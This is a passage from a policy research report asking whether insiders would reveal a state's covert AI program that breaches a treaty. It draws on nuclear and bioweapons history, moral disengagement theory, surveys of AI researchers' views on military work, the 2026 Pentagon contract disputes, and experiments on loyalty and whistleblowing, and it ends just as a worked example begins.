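Scientists in the US nuclear weapons laboratories had a stronger case than the Soviet biologists, since their rival undoubtedly had nuclear weapons. Their work was also lawful, and the public knew about it in outline. Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who had feared dying in a nuclear war, debated a scientist from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California who believed that the work was "important and honorable," according to MIT News. In 1987 Gusterson moved to Livermore to live among the weapons scientists and study them.

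Gusterson told the antinuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott, in an interview she published, that many of the weapons scientists he met were Democrats and some had protested against the Vietnam War. He had expected conservatives who feared communism. About three-quarters of those he interviewed were practicing Christians. They saw little conflict between their values and their work because they were sure that nobody would ever use the weapons. A laboratory insider reports the same belief in *At Peace With The Bomb* and adds that most of the staff thought deterrence was enough to justify their careers.

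In Gusterson's view, people acquire this confidence on the job. In a passage from his book *Nuclear Rites* quoted by the Los Alamos Study Group, he says that a laboratory shapes its recruits' fears and excitements as well as their beliefs. Nuclear tests had a large part in this. According to MIT Technology Review's account of the book, a designer might work 80-hour weeks before a test, and its success strengthened the team's sense that competent people could control such weapons. Large AI training runs could have a similar effect, because engineers who have seen a dangerous system behave well many times may find it hard to keep thinking of it as dangerous.

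Some insiders doubted that their colleagues had thought their position through. A Los Alamos Study Group extract quotes Donald King, an administrator who quit and joined the antinuclear movement. He believed that most employees had needed a well-paid job and had never thought much about its morality. Rotblat said much the same about Los Alamos in 1944. Gusterson, an anthropologist, may have made the people he interviewed sound more reflective than they were by asking them about ethics.

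Gusterson also found that most of the staff did not know about Article 6 of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the nuclear powers promised to negotiate an end to the arms race. One warhead designer told him that the United States had made no such commitment, so Gusterson mailed him a copy of the treaty. An AI engineer could easily be as ignorant of what a treaty requires. Training engineers on its terms would be an easy precaution, at least in countries that intended to comply.

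Sometimes the justification limited what scientists would do. In the 1980s President Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles, although a treaty with the Soviet Union forbade it. Many scientists refused to support the plan. *An Ethical Evolution*, in American Scientist, attributes their refusal partly to the fact that the shield undermined deterrence, which they had used to justify their work. These scientists could object in public because the plan wasn't secret. But their refusal suggests that "we build it so that nobody will use it" was more than an excuse for at least some of them.

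### Moral disengagement

In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999), the psychologist Albert Bandura describes eight ways ordinary people switch off their moral standards so they can do harm without feeling guilty. There are examples of all eight in the weapons programs.

| Mechanism | How it works | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | The harm serves a good cause | Los Alamos scientists stayed to save American lives | Rotblat |
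| Euphemistic labeling | Mild words hide the harm | Weapons scientists called a bomb a "device" and spoke of people as "carbonized" | Caldicott |
| Advantageous comparison | Something else looks worse | A nuclear weapons scientist thought that working on conventional weapons would be immoral | Caldicott |
| Displacement of responsibility | An authority has decided | Alibek wondered who he was to argue with the defense minister | Alibek and Handelman |
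| Diffusion of responsibility | Many people each do a small part | Biopreparat developed the germs and left deployment to other officers | Alibek and Handelman |
| Disregarding consequences | The harm is out of sight | Target cities in America were "abstract concepts" to Alibek | Alibek and Handelman |
| Dehumanization | The victims count for less | Weapons professionals assumed that non-Western countries could not be trusted with nuclear weapons | Caldicott |
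| Attribution of blame | The other side forced us | The KGB told recruits that the Americans were cheating | Alibek and Handelman |

The example of dehumanization fits loosely, because distrusting a country is very different from seeing its people as less than human. The other examples fit well. Compartmentation diffuses responsibility almost automatically, because it gives each person a task that looks harmless on its own.

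Bandura stresses that the change is gradual, and Alibek's career follows that pattern. In 1975 he tried to escape from the program. In 1988 he and three colonels worked out how long it would take to fill missiles with enough anthrax to destroy large cities. He does not remember thinking about the millions of people the anthrax would kill. An inspectorate might therefore do best to reach new recruits before they get used to the work.

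Some of the mechanisms have experimental support. In a 1975 study by Bandura and two colleagues, participants chose how strong an electric shock to give people who performed a task badly. They chose stronger shocks when a group shared the decision, and when the experimenters had described the victims in degrading terms. (Nobody received a shock.) But choosing a shock in a laboratory is very different from spending a career in a weapons program.

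A more serious problem is that the theory assumes the conduct is wrong. It counts "the other side is cheating" as attribution of blame even when the claim is true. Bandura's list can explain how Alibek lived with his work, but the engineer cannot use it to judge whether the manager is right. A better test is what people do when the facts change. Rotblat left when the German threat disappeared, which suggests that the threat was his real reason for taking part.

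### Were some of them right to stay silent?

Some of these scientists were probably justified in staying silent. Germany had a nuclear project, and nobody at Los Alamos could safely assume that it would fail. A scientist who revealed the Manhattan Project in early 1944 would have told Germany that its enemies thought a bomb was feasible. Someone who considered this and kept quiet was not necessarily deceiving themselves. Scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory could also point out that the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a nuclear war, although nobody can prove that the weapons were the reason.

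Rotblat did not condemn everyone who stayed. Forty years later he wrote that "I cannot guarantee that I would not behave in the same way" if a similar situation arose. He also continued to separate opposing a weapon from revealing secrets about it. In the 1950s, he published an analysis showing that a new American hydrogen bomb was far more powerful than he had told the public. He based it on radioactive dust that had fallen on a Japanese fishing boat and used no inside knowledge, according to Brown. But he later proposed that citizens should report their own governments' treaty violations.

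No treaty banned the bomb, though, so the wartime scientists were not hiding a treaty violation. Among these groups, only the Soviet biologists were, and the claim that justified it was false for the whole time the treaty was in force. Few of them could have found that out. An engineer who has only a manager's word that the rival is cheating is in much the same position as Alibek in 1975.

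## What do AI researchers say and do about national security work?

A covert AI program would probably draw its staff from the profession that builds today's commercial models. AI researchers have argued openly about military contracts since 2018 and have given their views in several surveys, unlike Soviet biologists, who never debated their work in public. Many object to particular military uses, and thousands have signed petitions, but few have resigned over these uses. There is no well-known case of an AI researcher revealing classified details of a military project in protest.

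### What researchers said about military work

The two most useful surveys are from 2019 and 2020, before ChatGPT and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so they may not reflect current views. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences, about 17 percent of those they contacted. Each respondent considered two of three military uses of AI and said whether they supported or opposed other researchers in their country working on them.

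| Military use | Strongly opposed | Average, from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support) |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 58% | −1.3 |
| Surveillance tools for intelligence agencies | 20% | −0.3 |
| Logistics | 6% | 0.5 |

Zhang and colleagues then asked the opponents what they would do if their own organization took on the work. For each use, most said they would avoid the project, raise the matter with a superior and sign a petition. Of those who opposed work on autonomous weapons, 42 percent said they would resign or threaten to, which is 31 percent of all respondents. Twenty-five percent of all respondents said they would speak out to the media or online. Speaking to the media is the closest of these acts to disclosure, but the question did not involve a secret project or the risk of prison.

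In the same survey, researchers working in the United States rated their trust in the US military at 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 3, while the American public rated theirs at 1.56. The researchers gave the United Nations 1.74 and the European Union 1.98, and the public gave the United Nations only 1.06. This is some encouragement to anyone designing an inspectorate, because at least in 2019, many researchers would have trusted an international body more than the military officials running a secret program.

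AI researchers also seemed less worried than the public about rivalry with China. They rated the importance of companies and governments managing the risks of US-China competition over AI at 1.77 out of 3, while the public rated it at 2.52. A manager who justified a breach by pointing to China might therefore have persuaded fewer researchers than ordinary citizens. However, Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers may have thought the risks were real but doubted that careful management would reduce them.

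A survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found less hostility to the military. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports how AI professionals at US companies felt about working on projects funded by the Defense Department. About 38 percent felt positive, nearly 40 percent were neutral and less than a quarter felt negative. Only 160 people took part, a response rate of 4 percent, and those who didn't respond may have thought differently.

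The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, because objections depend heavily on what the AI would be used for. In an experiment within the CSET survey, each respondent read about one of five possible contracts. Of those who read about predicting extreme weather to help with disaster relief in the United States, 86 percent were willing to work on the contract, compared with 42 percent of those who read about headsets to make American soldiers more effective in battle. Only about 20 people read each version, but the difference between humanitarian and battlefield work was statistically significant.

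#### Does a foreign threat change minds?

Aiken and colleagues also listed nine factors that might make people more willing to do defense work, including a growing threat to the United States from foreign adversaries. Of the respondents who already felt positive about such work, 40 percent (about 21 of 53) chose that factor, compared with 9 percent (3 of 33) of those who felt negative. The answers come from a checklist, so they show what people thought would sway them rather than what did.

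Around 40 percent of all survey respondents said they would be more willing to work on a project if its applications were defensive. Describing a project as defensive may work best on people who already like defense work, and a covert program would mostly hire such people.

A larger RAND survey from 2021 suggests that most American software engineers would accept at least part of the argument. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, which compares its own findings with RAND's, reports that 1,178 engineers responded, a response rate of only 1.1 percent. Most were comfortable with a wide range of military uses, but 71 percent were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised. The trade publication ExecutiveGov reports that more than 75 percent of each group RAND surveyed saw Russia and China as serious threats, and that nearly 90 percent of participants thought military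 force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies.

Some AI workers would not know they were doing military work. In the CSET survey, only 17 percent always knew who funded their projects, and 31 percent knew more than half the time. These respondents worked at ordinary companies, which were not compartmentalizing work to hide a treaty breach.

### How many fear a catastrophe?

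More recent surveys have focused on whether AI could cause a catastrophe. The answers give some idea of how serious an insider would consider a treaty breach.

In the best-known baseline survey, from 2023, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 authors from leading AI publications and heard from 2,778, according to its *FAQ*. The median respondent put the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. The invitation did not mention risk, and people who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median of 5 percent, so the result doesn't depend on a few committed activists.

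*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 78 percent of 111 AI experts thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. A state could exploit this by hiring engineers who had never studied AI safety.

Concern about advanced AI appears to have grown in 2026. More than half of the researchers in one survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). In September, an Anthropic researcher put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at over 10 percent, after a colleague resigned and accused the company of recklessness (McGreevy, 2026, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*). Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety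 researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

These fears make disclosure more likely, but it is hard to say by how much. Many people who consider AI dangerous keep building it, partly because they reason, as weapons scientists have, that "if we don't, they will."

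#### Researchers in China

The evidence on researchers in China is much thinner. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collected public statements by technical and policy leaders in both countries. It found experts in each country who worried about AI escaping human control and about an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. But prominent people who speak publicly may not represent the engineers who would staff a secret project.

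The large surveys provide only indirect clues about researchers in China. Very few of the 2019 respondents worked there. Respondents who had been undergraduates in China rated the need to manage risks from US-China competition at 2.26 out of 3, compared with 1.59 for those who had studied in Europe. AI Impacts found that people who had studied in Asia gave higher estimates of extinction risk than others did. Many of these people had probably emigrated, so their answers are weak evidence of what colleagues who stayed think.

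### From Project Maven to the "Right to Warn"

In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage, and Google won an 18-month contract to work on it. The next year, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter saying the company "should not be in the business of war." Several resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published AI principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance. In the 2019 survey, 59 percent of researchers supported Google's decision and 9 percent opposed it.

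The Maven protest became the standard example of employee power, but protests at other companies achieved less. Also in 2018, Microsoft employees asked their company not to bid for a Pentagon cloud computing contract. Microsoft bid anyway and won the contract in 2019.

"A Right to Warn," an open letter published in June 2024, concerned safety rather than military work. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it, six of them anonymously. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism and to create an anonymous way to report risks to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to punish people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

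That last request comes unusually close to endorsing disclosure. The signers accepted that companies have legitimate secrets and that employees should first use a proper reporting process if one exists. An inspectorate could offer such a process. But most of the named signers had already left the companies concerned, and they had in mind employers' secrets rather than a state's.

### The Pentagon disputes of 2026

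Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its AI for lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that the company permit "all lawful use" instead, and Anthropic refused. The Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk and ordered the military and defense contractors to stop using its products within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court, and a judge later described it as illegal retaliation for protected speech.

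Employees at Google and OpenAI responded with a joint open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided," which urged their leaders to hold to the same limits. Some signed anonymously. OpenAI still announced its own Pentagon deal on the day of Anthropic's deadline. It said the deal preserved those limits, but some analysts found wide loopholes. The company's robotics lead, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned because OpenAI had not defined its safeguards before announcing the deal, according to daily.dev's *OpenAI robotics lead Caitlin Kalinowski quits in response to Pentagon deal*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologized for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it.

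In late April, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose." Under the agreement, the models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts said this wording is not binding. Nearly 600 employees signed a letter opposing the deal when news of it leaked. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Google DeepMind researcher who said about a thousand had signed by early May. Google did not back down this time, and told staff that it "proudly" works with the US military.

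#### Why protest was harder than in 2018

A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had learned from that affair. The company shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for employees to find each other. Layoffs and the prospect that AI could replace engineers had weakened their bargaining position. Google could also point out that several competitors had accepted similar terms and the one company to refuse had suffered for it.

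Although Google employees could read about the deal in the news, many did not know about it because the company had never clearly announced it. Organizing a protest would be close to impossible in a covert program, where a state can also monitor communications and forbid staff to discuss their work.

### One researcher's campaign

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent months trying to prevent the Google deal and described the effort in a July 2026 essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind*. The essay is one participant's account, and some of the people he criticizes would probably tell the story differently.

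In January, after federal agents shot and killed two people, Turner began asking how to stop Google from selling cloud services to the agencies involved. His campaign soon turned to the Pentagon. Turner thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary engineers quit, and that a large group of senior people would split up once management offered some of them bonuses to stay. So he focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a 2018 pledge never to support lethal autonomous weapons.

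About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean for help. Dean broke publicly with Google's silence by joining a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract limits and independent review, and sent it to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis passed it to two senior policy staff, who never gave Turner an assessment. Turner learned from a group chat that Google had signed.

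Turner, in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, concludes that society cannot rely on people with strong ethical views to stand firm. He cites the executives who signed the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons and stayed after the deal. Staying does not clearly break the pledge, because a contract that does not prohibit autonomous weapons may still never lead to any. Dean had left Google by early August but has not publicly linked his departure to the deal.

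Another of Turner's examples better illustrates the intention-action gap. At a conference in Paris, two days before Anthropic's deadline, members of an association for safe and ethical AI voted almost unanimously, by a show of hands, for a statement defending Anthropic's right to do business. The association's leaders promised a formal poll of members. According to Turner, the poll never took place and no statement appeared, even though signing one would have been far less risky than exposing a state secret.

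Turner cannot fully explain why he acted when others did not. His idea of a "responsible" research scientist was someone who sends the manager a worried message and does nothing more. Anger at the shootings pushed him to do more, and he kept a photograph of one of the victims on his phone as a reminder. Vanunu and Mirzayanov also seem to have needed an event to make them act on objections they had long held. An inspectorate cannot predict such events, so insiders would have to be able to reach it whenever one occurs.

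Turner was also careful with his employer's secrets. He avoided the media during the campaign, even off the record, and his essay leaves out most of the petition and the details of a lunch with Dean. He gave up his job over the deal and was unemployed when he wrote about it, but he still treated confidentiality as an obligation. A person can therefore make a large personal sacrifice and still be unwilling to disclose secrets.

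### The case for defense work

Many people in the field think researchers should help their country's military. Aiken and colleagues asked respondents for the most convincing reason to take Pentagon funding, and about 65 percent described some way of doing good, most often for their country. One cited "preventing bad things from happening." When respondents chose from a list of benefits, however, interesting problems ranked first. Similarly, curiosity was the most common reason Rotblat heard for staying at Los Alamos.

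Executives have made the patriotic case more forcefully. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, warned that the country would be "in trouble" if big technology companies turned their backs on the Defense Department. Alexander Karp, who runs the data analysis company Palantir, argued in 2020 that people who send soldiers into danger have a duty to equip them properly. Both companies sell to the government, so their leaders have a financial reason to hold these views. The arguments could still be right, because a democracy that cannot get good technology from its own companies may be less able to defend itself.

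According to *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Hassabis has argued that Google needs to work with governments so that democratic values prevail. Turner replies that even someone who accepts this could provide AI for some military purposes and refuse it for others. Anthropic's conduct supports this reply, since it did military work while rejecting two uses. The Pentagon's reaction shows how much such refusals may harm a company.

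A different argument is that people who stay can influence what happens. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave this as one reason to bid for the 2018 cloud contract, and Hassabis has said he wants to be involved when safety questions arise. Turner doubts the value of being involved, because Google's deal contained no binding concession to its critics. But nobody can know what the deal would have looked like without those critics, and Google did withdraw from bidding on a separate drone contract after an ethics review.

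A safety researcher who discovers the breach inside a covert AI program might be tempted to stay, reasoning that reporting it would put someone more reckless in charge, while staying offers a chance to prevent an accident. The people who worry most about catastrophe could therefore keep quiet. Their reasoning would be hard to disprove from the inside, since each small safety improvement would look like evidence that staying was right.

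### Petition, refusal, resignation and disclosure

Researchers who object to a project have done four quite different things, and surveys and news reports often treat them all as "protest."

| Act | Recent examples | How common | Could it happen in a covert program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petition | Letters at Google in 2018 and 2026 | More than 3,000 signers in 2018, about 1,000 in 2026 | Barely, because few people know and organizers would expose themselves |
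| Refusal | A researcher avoids a project or stops working | Unknown, since most cases stay private | Yes, but managers would notice |
| Resignation | Turner and a few others | A handful in each dispute | Only if the state lets people leave |
| Disclosure of secrets | Leaks about Google's deal | Several leaks of company information, no well-known case involving classified details | Yes |

Signing a petition is the most common action researchers take, because it takes little effort and others share the risk. Weapons scientists also petitioned against using the atomic bomb without revealing that it existed. A petition can affect a government as well as an employer. Some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because they remembered Maven and the Google signatures on the court brief, according to a New York Times report that Turner quotes. A state planning a covert program could therefore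 choose contractors whose employees have never protested.

**Refusal.** In 2019, 75 percent of AI researchers who opposed work on autonomous weapons said they would avoid it. Most such refusals leave no public trace because a researcher can join another team. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, used sick leave and holiday time to stop working the day after the classified deal became public. In a covert program, a refusal could remove a skilled worker without exposing the secret, and it would show managers whom to watch.

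**Resignation.** Turner left over the deal on June 9, 2026, and knew of only one other person who had done so, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android platform security. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Liguori left in October over Google's contracts with the US and Israeli militaries. That makes three publicly known resignations at Google, equal to about 0.3 percent of the number of people who signed the letter.

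In 2019, by comparison, 42 percent of those who opposed work on autonomous weapons said they would resign or threaten to. The two figures are not directly comparable, because some people may have made threats in private or left without giving a reason, and because Google's deal permits autonomous weapons without committing the company to build any. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that many researchers overestimated their willingness to give up their jobs.

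Fear of catastrophe may be a stronger motive. Biddle contrasts Liguori with a "wave" of AI researchers who quit over fears that AI might turn against humanity. A treaty that limits dangerous training would address those fears directly, so more people may object to a breach than have protested against military contracts.

**Disclosure.** People leaked company information during the 2026 disputes. News of Google's negotiations reached reporters before it reached most employees. The New York Times reported on the petition to Dean even though Turner had asked people not to share it; the petition had about 250 signers, and any one of them could have leaked it. A DeepMind researcher also criticized the deal anonymously to Fortune. OpenAI dismissed three researchers, who deny leaking anything. All of these people risked their jobs, but none risked a long prison sentence for revealing state secrets.

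A scientific culture of openness also does not imply that researchers will reveal dangerous secrets. In the 2019 survey, only 22 percent said that researchers must always share a trained model, and 59 percent supported reviewing research for possible harm before publication. Many researchers accept secrecy as a way to prevent misuse, and a state could give the same reason for keeping a program covert.

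#### What the pattern predicts

The number of people who protest falls steeply as the personal sacrifice grows, from thousands who sign to a few who resign. If each of the forty people who know about the hypothetical data center had a 0.3 percent chance of resigning in protest, the chance that at least one would resign is about 11 percent. The 0.3 percent figure comes from employees who had already objected in writing and could leave without breaking the law. An inspectorate also learns nothing from a resignation unless someone asks the person why they left, so a treaty could give inspectors the right to interview former staff.

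The same history also gives some reason to hope that insiders would report a covert program. Google's critics could object lawfully without disclosing secrets, and the deal they opposed was already public. An engineer in a covert program would have no petition to sign, and the press would not already know about the work, so some of the objections that went into open letters at Google might go to an inspectorate instead. The "Right to Warn" letter similarly defended public disclosure when no proper process exists.

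Neither reading has had a real test, but far fewer people resigned than signed, which favors the more pessimistic one. Selective hiring would make exposure even less likely. Google's protesters were part of a large, international workforce that had joined a civilian company, and Liguori, an Italian living in London, started out working on electricity grids. A secret program could instead recruit citizens who had chosen defense work, including people like the 38 percent in the CSET survey who already felt positive about it.

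## Would safety concerns outweigh national loyalty when a breach is called defense?

Safety concerns alone probably would not outweigh loyalty for most insiders, because fear of advanced AI can be a reason either to expose a covert program or to protect it. An engineer who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe may want the inspectorate to stop the program, while an equally worried colleague may want their own country to finish first because they believe the rival would be more reckless. No experiment has put anyone in this position, but researchers have studied parts of the decision, including how people weigh loyalty against fairness and whether they accept breaking a treaty that the other side has already broken.

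### Fairness against loyalty

*The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) treats reporting someone as a conflict between fairness, which requires the same rules for everyone, and loyalty, which favors one's own group. The paper includes five studies with online workers.

In the first study, 83 people rated how likely they would be to report seven offenses, from stealing $1 from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. Those who put fairness ahead of loyalty were more willing to report overall, with a correlation of 0.28. For the stabbing, the correlation was only 0.13 and could be due to chance. Perhaps it was weaker because almost everyone would report a killing. An insider who saw a treaty breach as equally grave might not weigh loyalty much either, but few people are likely to consider a training run that serious.

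Three experiments then tried to change which value people had in mind by having them write short essays about the importance of either fairness or loyalty before deciding whether to report someone. Scores run from 1 to 7, and the effect size is the difference between the groups in standard deviations.

| Decision | People | After fairness essay | After loyalty essay | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
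| Report the seven offenses (imaginary) | 142 | 4.98 | 4.47 | 0.47 |
| The same, with the essay presented as a separate study | 151 | 4.67 | 4.30 | 0.36 |
| Report another online worker's careless work | 157 | 4.36 | 3.72 | 0.37 |

An effect size of 0.4 means the average person in the fairness group was more willing to report than about two-thirds of the loyalty group. In the first experiment, the essays made the most difference when the offender was close to the participant. Willingness to report a relative averaged 4.44 after the fairness essay and 3.56 after the loyalty essay. The essays hardly affected willingness to report strangers, but insiders in a covert program would be reporting colleagues they know.

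In another of the five studies, 135 people recalled a time they had either reported someone they knew or decided not to. Those who had reported rated fairness as a stronger motive than loyalty (8.0 against 4.7 out of 10), while those who had kept quiet rated loyalty higher (7.6 against 4.5). This is weaker evidence than the experiments, because people may well describe their motives to make their choice look good.

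The experiment with the careless worker comes closest to real behavior, but the worker did not exist and the participants had nothing to lose. In a newspaper article about the research, Waytz and colleagues conceded that a five-minute writing task would not make government contractors leak secrets.

The essays may have an even smaller effect than the modest one found earlier. In *Conflicting Loyalties*, Van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) used similar essays in two experiments, with 393 and 192 people. Participants who wrote about fairness again reported somewhat more, but the difference was about half as large as before and could have been due to chance in both experiments.

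Van Houwelingen and colleagues also point out that loyalty can be a reason to speak up. Sophie Zhang, who leaked an internal Facebook memo in 2020, described being caught between loyalty to the company and loyalty to the world. Waytz and colleagues had already suggested presenting whistleblowing as a "larger loyalty" to society as a whole.

That advice is harder to follow when the state is breaking a treaty, because the nation is also a larger group, and an engineer can look beyond loyalty to forty colleagues but stop at loyalty to the country. In a third study by van Houwelingen and colleagues, with 355 people, those who tended to think abstractly identified more strongly with humanity, and perhaps with their own country too. Across the whole sample, identifying with humanity barely correlated with approving of whistleblowing (0.06), although the researchers report a link among people who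 value loyalty highly. So an inspectorate that appeals to humanity has no clear advantage over a manager who appeals to the nation.

### Doing wrong for the group

Staying silent can feel like a sacrifice for others. Dungan, Waytz and Young (2014), in *Corruption in the Context of Moral Trade-offs*, argue that a corrupt act may be a trade-off between moral concerns, such as impartiality and loyalty to one's group, rather than a choice between right and wrong. Organizational psychologists call one version of this "unethical pro-organizational behavior," which means breaking ethical or legal rules to help one's organization. At Volkswagen, for example, employees manipulated emissions data to protect the company's market position.

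*The Effect of Unethical Leadership on Employees’ Unethical Pro-Organizational Behaviour* (Harun and Taib, 2026) combined 20 results from 12 studies covering 6,892 people. Employees were more likely to act unethically to help their organization if their leaders behaved unethically. The correlation was about 0.28, which would account for roughly 8 percent of the variation. Results differed widely between studies. Small studies also tended to report larger effects, which suggests that some weak results may not have been published and that the true average could be lower.

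In a covert program, the leaders have already approved the breach. Harun and Taib describe how employees under such leaders can come to see misconduct as loyalty or strategic necessity, and the manager in the hypothetical case gives the engineer almost exactly these justifications. Staying silent is also easier than falsifying data, so people who would refuse to lie to an inspector might still avoid approaching one.

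An outside threat probably adds to the pressure. Davis and Silver (2004) surveyed Americans in the months after the September 11 attacks and found that people who felt more threatened supported civil liberties less. People who distrusted the government were less willing to trade liberty for security, however threatened they felt. The survey asked about national policy, so it is only indirect evidence about how a frightened team would treat a dissenting colleague. But it suggests that a warning about the rival would be most persuasive to staff who already trust the officials giving it. In 2019, AI researchers trusted the US military much less than the public did.

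The engineer will have heard the manager's argument before, applied to domestic rules rather than an international treaty. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), American officials and AI companies regularly cite the race with China as a reason to regulate AI lightly. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on the subject in 2025, he argued that the United States would beat China through innovation and that European-style rules would only burden developers.

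### Do people accept a breach if the other side cheated first?

People seem more willing to copy another country's cheating on trade than on weapons. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer (*Individuals or Issues?*, 2019) surveyed 1,851 Americans and 1,850 Germans. Each read about a country that had agreed five years earlier to cooperate with theirs on one of eight subjects, and some learned that it had since broken the agreement. Everyone then said whether their own country should end the cooperation and whether it should itself do what the agreement prohibited.

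Support for answering in kind was higher for trade and foreign investment than for the other six subjects, which included nuclear weapons and biological and chemical weapons. On weapons, the answers depended more on whether a person generally believes in repaying bad treatment, so news of a rival's cheating would presumably sway some insiders much more than others. The study was an early draft, and one of its questions was odd for Germans, many of whom would oppose a German nuclear weapon whatever another country did.

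People also distinguish between punishing a cheater and copying one. When Tingley and Tomz asked citizens of the United States and 25 other countries about climate change, they found little enthusiasm for making a country's restraint on fossil fuels depend on what others do. They found considerable support for economic sanctions and public shaming, especially against countries that were violating a treaty. An engineer who thinks this way might ask why the government has not taken its evidence of cheating to the inspectorate.

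Other experiments are less encouraging. Chu (2019), in *A Clash of Norms?*, found that Americans' views on abusing prisoners of war depended on how the enemy behaved. The effect was largest among people who believed the United States had a legal duty to treat prisoners humanely. They seem to have understood the law as a mutual promise that the enemy had broken. Teaching engineers about an AI treaty could therefore backfire if they believe the rival is violating it. Chilton, in *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*, likewise found qualified support for the idea that democracies may obey the laws of war when they expect the other side to do the same.

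Some people outside the United States also want to retaliate. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023) describes experiments in China in which learning about American protectionism reduced people's support for trade. In parallel experiments, it also reduced their support for cooperation on technology.

All of these studies were about how to respond to another country. *Strategies of Contestation* (Morse and Pratt, 2022) instead asked 2,529 Americans to imagine that their own government had broken a treaty on torture, trade or chemical weapons. In the chemical weapons case, the government had failed to destroy a stockpile. Some participants then read a defense from the government.

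In one group of defenses, the government attacked the treaty body's authority or said its own first duty was to protect American interests. Hearing one of these defenses, rather than no response, raised participants' belief that the government looks after its citizens by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. It also made them expect more violations. The appeal to national interest worked better than the attack on the treaty body, and the effects were similar for chemical weapons and trade. But no defense helped the government as much as a later finding that it had complied.

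Morse and Pratt did not test the claim that another country had cheated first, which would probably be more persuasive than an appeal to national interest alone. Their participants also knew that the violation was public and that people were debating it. Staff in a covert program would hear the justification from a manager and could not discuss it with outsiders.

Even so, a rival's suspected cheating does not always turn people against a treaty. By 2019 the United States had for years been accusing Russia of violating the INF Treaty, which banned both countries' intermediate-range missiles. In January of that year, CISSM (2019), a security research center at the University of Maryland, began a poll of 2,264 registered American voters. Two-thirds of those asked, including a majority of Republicans, opposed leaving the treaty. But many of these voters may have doubted the accusation or never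 heard of it, and leaving a treaty openly is different from cheating on it.

### What happens in an AI race?

The closest experiment on AI, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired people to race each other in a simple game. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and brought a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each extra round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

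Players facing a maximum risk of 60 percent and those facing 90 percent behaved almost identically, although the researchers had expected more safe choices at the higher risk. A player's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices, but the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had made one. Players who had fallen behind also tended to choose unsafe development more often, though this result was less consistent.

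If the same holds in real programs, being told that a rival is already cheating would influence people more than information about how dangerous the technology is. But Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment should test them. The players could also see what their opponents did, while the engineer has to rely on what a manager says. An unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it, so the game cannot show how people would act if losing control of an AI system could kill everyone.

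Survey evidence also suggests that fear of AI need not turn people against an AI program. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI. People who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of these uses, contrary to what the researchers expected. Perhaps some of them thought their country could not safely go without such a dangerous technology, but the survey shows only that the two attitudes are correlated. People who saw AI as beneficial were also more supportive, so some supporters may have both admired and feared it.

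### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers to show how an insider who cares only about preventing a catastrophe could reach either conclusion.

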